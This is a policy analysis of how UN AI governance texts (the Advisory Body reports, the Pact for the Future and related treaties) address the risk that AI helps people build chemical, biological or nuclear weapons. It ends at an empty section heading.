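# Weapons of mass destruction in the UN's AI governance texts: the High-level Advisory Body, the Pact for the Future and the Scientific Panel on AI

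## Disarmament and AI at the United Nations: the background

The United Nations (UN) began producing texts on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Member states then adopted two agreements that deal with AI, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, and created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments and AI companies see a danger that AI could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The UN has worked on such weapons since 1946, through committees, treaties and offices that long predate its work on digital technology and developed separately from it.

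### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

The UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction (WMD) in 1948 to identify the weapons outside its remit. The definition covers atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to these. It appears in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), a chapter of the yearbook of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Radioactive material weapons are now called radiological weapons, which the United Nations describes as devices that would scatter radioactive substances without a nuclear explosion. The General Assembly affirmed the definition in 1977, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* by UNRCPD, the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific.

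In current usage, WMD means nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The clause about future weapons allows for new kinds of weapon, but it has little bearing on an AI system that helps someone make an existing kind. A pathogen that someone cultivates on a chatbot's advice to spread disease is still a biological weapon.

### The disarmament machinery

All member states debate arms and international security in the First Committee of the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on the committee's recommendation on 24 January 1946, setting up a commission on the problems raised by the discovery of atomic energy, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*. The committee's sessions follow a fixed order, from a general debate through discussions by theme to action on draft resolutions. States negotiate disarmament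 treaties outside the committee, and the United Nations lists the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva as the only multilateral forum for doing so. States negotiated the ban on chemical weapons there.

UNODA is the part of the UN Secretariat that serves these bodies. It dates from 1983, according to the United Nations, and supports the General Assembly, the Security Council and individual states. On WMD it works with separate organisations that have their own inspectors and laboratories, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material. UNODA's *Weapons of mass destruction* also describes the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from 1987 and allows him to investigate allegations that someone has used chemical or biological weapons. Because the mechanism requires an alleged use, it cannot be applied to a weapon that is still in preparation.

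The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It has 189 States Parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Articles III and IV matter most when a private individual is making the weapon. Article III forbids states to help or encourage anyone to acquire biological weapons, and Article IV requires each state to take whatever national measures are needed to prevent their development on its territory. Under Article VI, a state that suspects a breach can ask the Security Council to investigate, though any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the inquiry.

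The BWC has an Implementation Support Unit but no organisation to implement it. The parties created the unit in 2006 to run their meetings, collect their annual declarations and help new members join. It sits in UNODA's Geneva branch, and the parties fund it. In 2022 they agreed to increase its staff from three to four, according to the background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…* (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The declarations cover subjects such as high-risk research centres, disease outbreaks and vaccine production facilities, and a record 113 states have submitted them for a single year. States choose what to report about themselves, and no inspector checks the declarations.

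The parties have been trying to fix this. In 2022 they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, as well as developments in science and technology. The parties urged the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. In August 2025 delegates were still going through the chair's draft recommendations, and the group can adopt its report only by consensus. The next Review Conference, the five-yearly meeting at which the parties can decide on such a report, must take place by 2027.

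**Chemical weapons.** The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) entered into force in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies that states comply with it. The treaty's schedules list the chemicals to which its verification measures apply. Each party must also make it a crime under national law for people to do what the treaty forbids states to do, as the OPCW explains in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

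Treaties bind governments, and for a long time international law offered less protection against non-State actors such as terrorist groups or lone chemists. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*, the Security Council filled that gap on 28 April 2004. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, every state must refrain from supporting non-State actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, pass and enforce laws that prohibit them from making or acquiring such weapons, and control related materials within its territory and at its borders. The resolution defines a non-State actor as any "individual or entity" that acts without a state's lawful authority, which includes a single person as well as an armed group.

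It is less clear whether resolution 1540 covers the AI model on that laptop. Its definition of related materials includes "technology" that could be used to design or produce these weapons, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers that technology or a state has put it on a national control list. A government could therefore bring certain AI models or biological design tools under the resolution by listing them, but the text the Council adopted in 2004 does not oblige it to do so.

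The 1540 Committee, a committee of the Council, oversees the resolution and reports that its mandate runs until the end of November 2032. Its resources are limited, and in March 2026 only six of the nine posts in its Group of Experts were filled, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the Council. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* calls for a fully staffed group and says that agreement on the committee's annual programme of work "cannot be taken for granted".

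### The general purpose criterion

The BWC and the CWC both use the general purpose criterion, which bans or allows an agent according to the purpose it serves. Article I of the BWC, quoted in UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" when their types and quantities have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban is therefore "not absolute", according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

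A laboratory that grows a modest amount of the anthrax bacterium to develop or test a vaccine acts lawfully, and its government may report the vaccine plant in its annual declaration. If the laboratory grows the same strain to fill a spray tank, it is making a biological weapon. It would also come under suspicion if it grew far more than any vaccine programme could use, because the quantity must fit the purpose.

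Article II of the CWC works the same way. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that suit it, according to the treaty text on PacLII, a legal database for the Pacific islands. The OPCW explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that a chemical intended for use as a weapon is a chemical weapon whether or not it appears in the treaty's schedules. Both treaties cover toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, such as ricin from castor beans.

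The two bans therefore cover new agents as well as known ones. If an AI system proposed a new poison, the CWC would prohibit it from the moment someone made it as a weapon, without any amendment to the treaty. The BWC would likewise prohibit an engineered microbe made as a weapon. The weak point is detection. Inspectors can look for listed chemicals, but a new molecule is on no list, and intentions are much harder to inspect. The criterion also applies only to substances and equipment, so it does not ban software that gives advice about them. The treaties can reach such software only indirectly, through the duty not to assist anyone in acquiring a weapon and the duty to pass national laws.

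### AI in the disarmament debate

AI bears on these weapons because making one takes expertise as well as materials, and an AI system may supply some of the expertise. Palayer and Bruun (2025) warn in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that some civilian models could help malicious actors gain the critical knowledge needed to develop and use prohibited weapons. Specialists use the term "uplift" for the ability a person gains from AI beyond what earlier tools already gave them, and they disagree about how large it is.

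The First Committee has taken up AI mainly as a technology for armed forces. Palayer and Bruun recount that the international debate concentrated for about a decade on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage a target without further human intervention. Since 2023 it has widened to other military uses, such as software that helps commanders plan and choose targets. WMD came into this debate briefly in September 2024, when 63 countries at a Seoul summit on responsible military AI adopted a Blueprint for Action in which they stressed the need to prevent AI from contributing to WMD proliferation.

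The Netherlands and South Korea then took the substance of the Blueprint to the UN as a draft resolution. The version that the General Assembly adopted as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024 does not mention WMD, although 63 states had endorsed the Blueprint's WMD clause three months earlier. It passed with 159 votes in favour, 2 against (Russia and North Korea) and 5 abstentions. Palayer and Bruun note the omission but give no reason for it. The Russian objections they report concern other matters, including unclear terms and the risk of fragmenting existing talks, so it would be a guess to say that states fought over the WMD clause.

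### The digital track

The UN's civilian work on AI grew out of a separate effort on digital cooperation. In June 2019 a panel of experts appointed by the Secretary-General published *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, which recommended that he name an envoy on technology, according to ICANNWiki's *Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. Guterres issued a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in 2020. The envoy's office became the UN's contact point on digital matters for governments, companies and researchers. According to ODET's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, it was meant to speed up digital cooperation so that the world could reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and other issues, by 2030.

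In 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation that called for a Global Digital Compact to set out shared principles. *Who we are*, by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), presents the Advisory Body of 2023 and the adoption of the Compact in 2024 as later steps in the same process. In paragraph 72 of the Compact, member states asked for a more permanent office, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. The General Assembly agreed on 24 December 2024, the same day it adopted its resolution on military AI. A week later the envoy's office became ODET. One of its main tasks is to follow up on the Compact, "including its decisions on AI governance", according to ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025).

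This history helps to explain the tone of the later AI texts. ODET's work centres on the widening divide between countries that build digital technology and countries that can only consume it. Officials and diplomats on this track came to AI through questions of access, skills and rights, whereas those who work on the BWC or resolution 1540 start by asking who might be building a weapon.

### Timeline and legal weight

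The main dates on the AI side run from the start of the Advisory Body to the second session of the Global Dialogue, planned for May 2027.

| Date | Event | Kind of act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October 2023 | The Secretary-General convenes the Advisory Body, with 39 members from 33 countries, for 12 months | Decision of the Secretary-General |
| December 2023 | The Advisory Body delivers its interim report | Expert report |
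| September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* | Expert report |
| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex | Assembly resolution 79/1 |
| 24 December 2024 | The Assembly adopts a text on AI in the military domain | Assembly resolution 79/239 |
| 1 January 2025 | ODET replaces the technology envoy's office | Assembly resolution 79/258 |
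| August 2025 | The Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, both confined to AI outside the military domain | Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| 2026 | The Panel, 40 experts appointed by the Assembly, publishes its Preliminary Report | Expert report |
| July 2026 | The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva | Meeting |
| May 2027 | The Global Dialogue is due to meet for the second time | Meeting |

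The opening date comes from the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Palayer and Bruun date the body's creation to December 2023, but by then it had been working for weeks.

The right-hand column matters because these acts differ in legal force. The Advisory Body's report is expert advice, and its members served in a personal capacity, so their recommendations did not commit even the governments that some of them worked for. Member states adopt General Assembly resolutions, but those on peace and disarmament are recommendations, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *United Nations General Assembly* explains. A government that ignores the Pact for the Future breaks a political promise but no law. The Assembly does have power over the UN's own structure, so it could create ODET and the Panel by vote.

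A treaty binds only the states that join it. Egypt has signed the BWC without ratifying it and Israel has done neither, so neither country is a party. The Security Council can bind all UN members when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. It did so with resolution 1540, which is "legally binding on all" UN members, as Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) points out, and so binds Egypt and Israel. Nothing in the table is a treaty or a Chapter VII resolution, so for a state that wants to stop someone on its territory from building a weapon with the help of AI, the legal duties still come from texts of 1972, 1993 and 2004.

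## The High-level Advisory Body's two reports

The Advisory Body wrote two reports, both called *Governing AI for Humanity*. In the interim report of December 2023, the members warned in one sentence that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. The final report of September 2024 does not repeat this warning in its risk chapter or recommendations. It still mentions chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but mostly as examples of dangerous technologies that governments brought under control.

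### Mandate and members

The Secretary-General's terms of reference appear in an annex to the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023). He asked the body to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. He did not limit it to civilian AI or single out any kind of harm. Its second report was allowed to include detailed proposals for a new international agency. The body also had to avoid duplicating forums that already dealt with AI and "fully respect current UN structures". These requirements gave the members a reason to leave biological weapons to the disarmament machinery, although the terms also encouraged them to work with UN entities in related fields.

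A small secretariat in the technology envoy's office supported the body, using money from donors. The members split into five working groups, on opportunities, risks, interoperability, norms and international institutions. They also planned closer studies of eight fields, which included national security and health but not disarmament or biosecurity.

Guterres chose the 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations. The United Nations says their expertise covered public policy, science, technology, anthropology and human rights, among other fields, but does not mention arms control or biosecurity. At least one member, the technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, knew arms control well, having served as India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. Another, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded a research centre in Cambridge that studies catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics. The interim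 report lists the members by name only, so it does not show how many others had similar backgrounds. Still, the body had members who knew the subject, so a lack of expertise does not explain its thin treatment of WMD.

### The interim report's warning

The interim report came out on 21 December 2023, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). The body had formed only two months earlier, as the law professor David Kaye pointed out in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). The report's thirty or so pages deal mostly with principles and the jobs an international institution might do.

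The UN AI Advisory Body wrote in paragraph 70 that "AI models could lower the barriers for access to weapons of mass destruction". The list then continues with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons, bots that could damage markets, and AI that escapes human control. The body cited no evidence for the claim about weapons of mass destruction and did not specify the weapon, who might want it or which barrier AI would lower. It may have had in mind a terrorist who learns from a chatbot how to grow a pathogen, or a government that uses AI to speed up a weapons programme.

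The members used this list of dangers to argue for the sixth of the seven functions they had set out for international governance of AI, which was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. They suggested modelling the reporting on the IAEA's practices on nuclear safety and security and the World Health Organization's surveillance of disease. They expected enforcement and an emergency response capacity to take more than three years to set up.

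The Advisory Body's members also thought that work could start within 6 to 12 months on rating existing and upcoming AI models, from "untenable" down to low or no risk. An international body doing this rating could have judged whether a model gave dangerous help with pathogens before a company released it. The members left the rating scheme out of their final recommendations.

The remaining references to these weapons are brief. The members included AI's "interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence" in a list of risks grouped by who might suffer from them, next to autonomous cars and without explanation. They also observed that international organisations have decades of experience with dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and hostile uses, and gave chemical and biological weapons and nuclear energy as examples. They reviewed eleven institutions for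 lessons, including the IAEA but not the OPCW. The interim report does not mention the BWC or UNODA, or use the word "disarmament".

Autonomous weapons got much more attention than WMD. The members described the targeting of human beings by autonomous machines as a "red line" that no one should cross. Their sample questions for the coming consultations included how risk assessments should treat autonomous weapons, but none were about WMD.

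### References in the final report

The final report followed on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) reports that members consulted more than 500 experts in 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects, including peace and security, and received over 250 written submissions.

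The final report is about three times as long as the interim one and refers to WMD more often. The table lists the references to these weapons, their treaties and the organisations that deal with them. It covers the interim report, and the part of the final report that comes before its discussion of an international agency.

| Report | Place | Subject | Role in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
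| Interim | Box on categories of risk | AI's "interaction" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence | List of risks |
| Interim | Paragraph 31 | Experience with chemical and biological weapons and nuclear energy | Analogy |
| Interim | Paragraphs 43–44, 68 and 72 | The IAEA | Model for AI institutions |
| Interim | Paragraph 55 | UN agencies' work on AI and arms control | Passing reference |
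| Interim | Paragraph 70 | Easier access to WMD | List of risks, in support of a proposed function |
| Final | Summary, paragraph lxvii | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the regimes that limit them | Analogy |
| Final | Box on categories of risk | AI's "interaction" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems | List of risks |
| Final | Chart of UN documents | The BWC and the CWC | Inventory |
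| Final | Summary, footnote 5, and footnote 29 | UNODA's work on AI in military systems | Note to the policy dialogue |
| Final | Summary, footnote 7, and footnote 41 | UNODA's disarmament fellowship | Note to the capacity network |
| Final | Footnote 17 | UNODA and the IAEA as respondents to a UN survey | Background note |
| Final | Footnote 27 | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the CWC and the BWC | Note to the policy dialogue |
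| Final | Paragraphs 196–202 | Chemical, biological and nuclear controls | Analogy |
| Final | Paragraphs 208–209 | The IAEA, the OPCW and the BWC | Models for a possible agency |

Of the fourteen entries, only paragraph 70 of the interim report concerns AI helping someone obtain such a weapon. Most other uses of the word "weapon" in the two reports concern autonomous weapons.

The final report comes closest to a warning in the entry in its box on categories of risk. The members changed "defence" to "systems" and again did not explain the phrase. It could conceivably cover a model that advises a chemist on making a nerve agent, but it more naturally describes AI connected to a sensor network or to the command of nuclear forces.

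A separate box on national and international security deals with the risk of terrorists acquiring AI systems. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI lists "proliferation to non-State actors" among the challenges of military AI, and asks states to set up controls that keep powerful AI systems from criminal and terrorist groups. This resembles the duties in resolution 1540, with AI in place of WMD, although the Body does not refer to the resolution. Its concern is that a dangerous group might acquire a military system. Someone who asks a civilian chatbot for help with a toxin already has access to the system, so the controls that matter are the developer's. The box covers that case only in one general sentence, which asks industry "and other actors" to consider ways of preventing misuse for malicious or unintended military purposes.

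In the same box, the members noted that 120 states supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons and urged governments to follow up on the call to finish negotiating it by 2026.

In a chart of UN documents relevant to AI, the members listed 27 existing instruments that "may apply" to it, including the BWC and the CWC, both under UNODA. They marked the BWC as binding but not the CWC, which is also a binding treaty. The omission is more than a printing error, because their total of 23 binding instruments adds up only if the CWC is left out. It suggests that nobody checked the chart with chemical weapons in mind.

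The term "weapons of mass destruction" still appears in a footnote on the legal norms that could underpin a policy dialogue at the UN. There, the members cited the three main treaties on these weapons alongside human rights and environmental agreements, but did not explain how any of the three relates to AI. In two other footnotes, they suggested that UNODA could contribute to the dialogue on "regulating AI in military systems". This leaves out UNODA's work on biological weapons, which would be the relevant part if a civilian were using a commercial model.

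### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The body also commissioned a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. The technology envoy's office ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024 and received answers from 348 AI experts in 68 countries. The office invited people from its own networks and the body's, including participants in the deep dives, and added others along the way to improve the balance. The sample is broad but not random, so the percentages describe these 348 people, not AI experts in general.

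The main question was how concerned each expert was that harms from AI, existing or new, would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. Respondents answered for 14 areas on a scale from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("very concerned"), and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI added the top two answers together:

| Area | Example given to respondents | Concerned or very concerned |
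| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage to information integrity | Disinformation, impersonation | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | Autonomous weapons | 75% |
| Inequalities from control over AI | Concentration of wealth and power | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-State actors | Crime, terrorism | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | Biased AI in hiring or criminal justice | 67% |
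| Use by states that harms individuals | Mass surveillance | 65% |

None of the 14 areas mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The two closest are armed conflict and malicious use, but the examples given for both drew respondents' attention to other risks. Someone who ticked "very concerned" about malicious use may have been thinking of phone fraud with cloned voices. The 72% therefore does not show whether experts feared AI-assisted biological weapons.

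The scores covered only the eighteen months from May 2024 to November 2025, so an expert who thought that AI would become dangerous in a laboratory around 2028 could still have given a low score. The scale also measured concern, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A rare event that could kill millions might therefore score the same as a common one that causes people to lose their jobs.

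The office asked the experts, in an open question, which groups they feared would be harmed. Of 188 usable answers, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. The members took such answers as support for their "vulnerability-based" approach, in which policy starts from who is at risk and where, rather than from the type of risk. This works well for biased hiring software, which harms identifiable people. But a contagious pathogen has no obvious place in a list sorted by victims, because it threatens more or less everyone.

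### The case for an international agency

The terms of reference of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had invited proposals for a new AI agency, but its members decided against one for the time being. Their main reasons were that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had shown little interest in "an expensive new organization". Commenters on the interim report had also argued that such powers would first require treaty obligations. The members considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year and proposed a small office in the Secretariat.

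This decision may explain why the members dropped the warning about WMD. In the interim report, the warning had helped to justify global monitoring and emergency response, which are among the functions the members later set aside. They gave no reason for dropping the warning, so this explanation is an inference from the two texts.

They still discussed what an agency might look like if AI became more dangerous, and the weapons treaties supplied much of the material.

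**Chemical weapons.** The members traced the control of chemical weapons from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 to the CWC of 1993. Over that time, states limited access to dual-use chemicals, set rules for storing and using them, and banned their use as weapons. The members took the idea of continuous scientific advice from the OPCW, whose Scientific Advisory Board provides it. They saw a parallel in Article XII of the BWC, under which the Review Conferences take new science into account.

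On biology, the members looked at research as well as weapons. In 1975 scientists accepted limits on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Experiments that seemed more dangerous needed stronger containment, and researchers in effect could not do experiments that nobody could be sure of containing. The same approach could apply to AI, with stricter safeguards for more capable models and no release where no safeguard is adequate, though the members did not develop the comparison that far. They cited the restrictions on human cloning as the sort of red line that AI research might one day need.

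**Nuclear energy.** The IAEA is based on what the members called a "grand bargain". States share the benefits of nuclear technology in energy, agriculture and medicine, and in exchange guarantee not to turn it into weapons. The members thought that AI differs from nuclear energy in several ways. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials that only some countries have and that governments largely control. AI is a loose term for many technologies, and companies develop much of it. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, whereas the weaponisation of AI "promises to be neither".

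The Advisory Body's members wrote four paragraphs on nuclear energy and one on chemistry. Chemistry is arguably the better comparison for AI, because private companies make dual-use chemicals for ordinary customers, much as they make AI models.

All these comparisons treat AI as a dangerous technology that needs its own treaty or agency. They leave out cases where AI helps someone make a weapon that a treaty already bans. The CWC and the BWC apply in those cases, and the useful question is what the OPCW and the BWC's parties should do about AI models that help people make poisons or pathogens. The members asked only what a future AI agency could learn from the OPCW and the BWC.

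They did see a weakness in their own position. AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, they wrote, so a response that begins only when a threat has emerged may come too late. Their answer was a watching brief: the scientific panel would follow developments and could commission research on whether an agency had become necessary. They also suggested developments that might trigger a move towards one:

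- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said was not present in current systems

A model could help a small group produce a pathogen without meeting any of these conditions. It might be obedient, easy to trace to its developer and well short of superintelligence. The members offered the list as possibilities, so governments could add a condition about WMD. Still, the list shows which dangers the members associated with an agency.

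The agency they sketched could still have dealt with the problem. Its possible functions included monitoring AI systems that might threaten international peace and security, investigating reports of misuse, and coordinating emergency responses. The members said its design could draw on "relevant agencies" and counted the BWC among them, although that treaty has no agency.

### What the seven recommendations could carry

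None of the seven recommendations mentions chemical or biological weapons, but some are general enough to cover them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave enough detail to judge which ones do.

The **scientific panel** has the best claim to cover weapons of mass destruction. The members wanted 30 to 50 experts to publish an annual report on the capabilities and risks of AI, along with quarterly digests on how it could serve the Sustainable Development Goals. The panel would also issue ad hoc reports on emerging issues, "in particular the emergence of new risks". Evidence that a new model could guide a novice through producing a toxin would fit that description. The panel could set up working groups and invite UN entities to join them, and UNODA is in the chart of UN documents that the members referred to for a list of candidates. The panel's weakness is that it would not necessarily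 do its own research. It would depend on tests by companies, national institutes and outside scientists, who are least likely to publish their most worrying results.

The **policy dialogue** would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year, with one meeting perhaps focused more on risks. Participants could voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" the capacity of state agencies to respond. This would include an outbreak traced to AI-assisted work but probably not a plot that the police stopped in time, although other governments could learn more from the plot. Governments would also hesitate to describe either case in front of companies and campaign groups, since the details might help future plotters. The members did not propose a confidential channel for such cases.

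A third proposal, the **AI standards exchange**, would keep a register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems and identify where new ones are needed. The members said, in a box on safety standards, that such standards should cover risks to national and international security and public safety. The exchange could point out, for example, that there is no common test of whether AI systems give dangerous biological advice. Standards bodies would then have to write the test, but nobody would be required to use it. The members also noted that safety standards might one day give an agency something to verify.

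The **AI office** would support the other bodies and advise the Secretary-General. One of its first tasks would be to help states discuss "risk thresholds and safety frameworks" across jurisdictions, and a threshold for help with biological weapons would belong in that discussion. But the office might not take up the subject, because the members wanted it to focus on civilian applications of AI and did not name UNODA among the UN bodies that could supply its staff. Their list, which was not exhaustive, named agencies for telecommunications, education, human rights, trade and development, together with the UN's university. A focus on civilian uses need not rule the subject out, since a commercial chatbot is still a civilian product when a criminal uses it, but it makes it easier for officials to treat anything to do with weapons as another department's business.

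The other three proposals are about spreading the benefits of AI. The **capacity development network** would give researchers and officials in poorer countries training, computing power and data. The **global fund** would pay for such resources and for a store of AI models and datasets. Both include safety testing, so the network could train officials to recognise misuse and the fund could pay for tests of biological risk. By design, they would also put more capable tools into more hands. The members wanted testing built into the shared infrastructure but named no hazard to test for.

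The **data framework** would make training data easier to find and share across borders. Most data carry no weapons risk, but detailed information on how changes to a virus affect its spread could be dangerous if used to train a biological AI model. The members acknowledged that some data need protection for reasons of "safety and security", and described data trusts, in which trustees control access on the owners' behalf. Such a trust could restrict access to dangerous pathogen data, but the members had patients, communities and businesses in mind.

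As written, the seven proposals would allow the panel to assess chemical and biological misuse, the dialogue to discuss it, and the exchange to find gaps in the testing for it. None of them would require a company to test a model or a state to report an incident.

### Criticism and the body's defence

While the High-level Advisory Body was still at work, some respondents to its interim report called for a new entity with "muscle and teeth" that would do more than coordinate, according to the Body's summary of the feedback. Such an entity could have made demands on companies whose models posed severe risks.

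Others valued the coordination. Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) welcomed the members' work as a possible opening for the UN to lead in a fragmented field, though the advocacy group had supported the members throughout and was not a neutral observer. Guterres also presented the project in broad terms. In his launch message, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, he spoke of immediate and long-term risks, "including to human rights", and of the concentration of AI's power in a few countries and companies.

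The members had reasonable grounds for keeping their recommendations general. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its report as a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. The report also had to address the concerns of very different governments. By the body's count, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. For many of them, the pressing problem was a lack of computing power, data and trained people. A report centred on terrorists and pathogens might have looked to them like an argument for keeping the technology in rich countries. The members also said they had concentrated on near-term matters grounded in science, and in 2024 specialists still disagreed about how much AI helped with biological weapons.

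This explains why chemical and biological misuse did not dominate the report, but not why the report left it out altogether. The members included a box on children, another on data trusts and a call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and majority consensus had not kept the warning out of the interim report. They could easily have added a sentence asking the scientific panel to examine the danger together with UNODA and the OPCW. Without it, the diplomats who later designed the panel had no recommendation from the UN's own experts that the panel should look at biological or chemical weapons.

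## The Pact for the Future

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body released its final report. The United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* contains 56 numbered actions on subjects from hunger to outer space. Actions 13 to 27 form the chapter on international peace and security. Action 25 covers nuclear weapons, Action 26 covers chemical and biological weapons, and Action 27 covers AI, but no clause in these three actions connects AI with the weapons.

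Negotiators had reason to connect AI with weapons of mass destruction. In December 2023, a month before their first draft, the Advisory Body warned in its interim report that AI could make such weapons easier to obtain.

### Action 25: nuclear weapons

In Action 25, leaders recommitted to eliminating nuclear weapons and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to honour existing security assurances, which include pledges not to use nuclear weapons against countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones. They also agreed to prevent existing norms from eroding and to "take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war".

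AI could help a government or an armed group with the science of building a nuclear weapon. It could also give false warnings to leaders who already have such weapons. Action 25 does not specifically address either danger. The promise to take all possible steps is broad enough to cover false warnings. A government that wants a rule on human control of nuclear launches could therefore cite it, but other governments could reply that they never agreed to such a rule.

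In the zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), which was dated 26 January and opened the negotiations, nuclear-weapon states were to prevent any use of the weapons, "including through mistake or miscalculation". This wording was more useful than the later text because it would cover a false alarm from an automated warning system. Negotiators had dropped the phrase by July.

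### Action 26: chemical and biological weapons

Leaders opened Action 26 by declaring any use of chemical and biological weapons unacceptable, "by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances". They also promised to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Of the eight clauses that follow, four, (b) to (e), concern weapons of mass destruction. Another supports work towards a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament, and the other three deal with conventional arms such as landmines, rifles and ammunition.

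**Clause (b)** commits governments to pursue a world free of chemical and biological weapons and to identify and hold accountable anyone who uses them. The second, more specific commitment applies only after an attack, when an AI company's records of what a user asked its model might help investigators.

In **clause (c)**, governments agreed to improve how they anticipate, prevent and prepare for "emerging and evolving biological risks", whether the release of a biological agent is natural, accidental or deliberate. An AI model that helps a novice grow a pathogen is easy to describe as an emerging biological risk, so the clause could support work on AI as written. But it also covers influenza and laboratory leaks, so a health ministry could fulfil it by improving outbreak surveillance, without examining any AI models. Before the summit, the United Nations had promised "measures to coordinate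 on biological threats, natural and deliberate" in *Summit of the Future 2024*, and clause (c) leaves governments to work out those measures later.

Under **clause (d)**, governments are to develop measures, "including possible legally binding measures", to strengthen the norms against biological weapons. This closely resembles the task the BWC's parties gave their working group in 2022. A legally binding measure could in principle require states to control AI tools that assist weapon-makers, though leaders gave no examples.

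In the one-line **clause (e)**, governments agree to strengthen measures that prevent non-State actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540 already requires such measures. This clause best fits AI-assisted weapon-making because it applies before an attack, covers all weapons of mass destruction, and concerns private individuals as well as organised groups. A government would be carrying it out if it required companies to test their AI models for dangerous advice, or required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers.

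Action 26 gives less attention to chemical weapons than to biological ones. It does not name the CWC or the OPCW, and it has no chemical counterpart to clause (c). This gap matters for AI because software that proposes new toxic molecules creates an emerging chemical risk, which only the general promises in clauses (b) and (e) cover.

### Action 27: emerging technologies

Action 27 concerns "new and emerging technologies" and the risks of their misuse. Its five clauses cover an arms race in outer space, autonomous weapons, digital divides between countries, military AI, and the Secretary-General's regular report on science and technology.

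Governments agreed to "advance with urgency" the discussions on autonomous weapons in an existing group of governmental experts. They aim to develop an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it could be a treaty or something weaker.

Clause (d) is the only one of the five that names AI. Governments will "continue to assess" the risks and possible opportunities of its military applications. The clause would arguably cover an army that used AI to design a nerve agent, since that is a military application, although an illegal one, but it would not cover a civilian who asked a commercial chatbot for the same help. Leaders addressed civilian AI mainly in the Global Digital Compact, which they annexed to the Pact.

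The difference matters because the general purpose criterion in the BWC and the CWC applies equally to soldiers and civilians, whereas Action 27 sorts AI by the kind of use before anyone has considered the danger.

### Terrorism, science and global shocks

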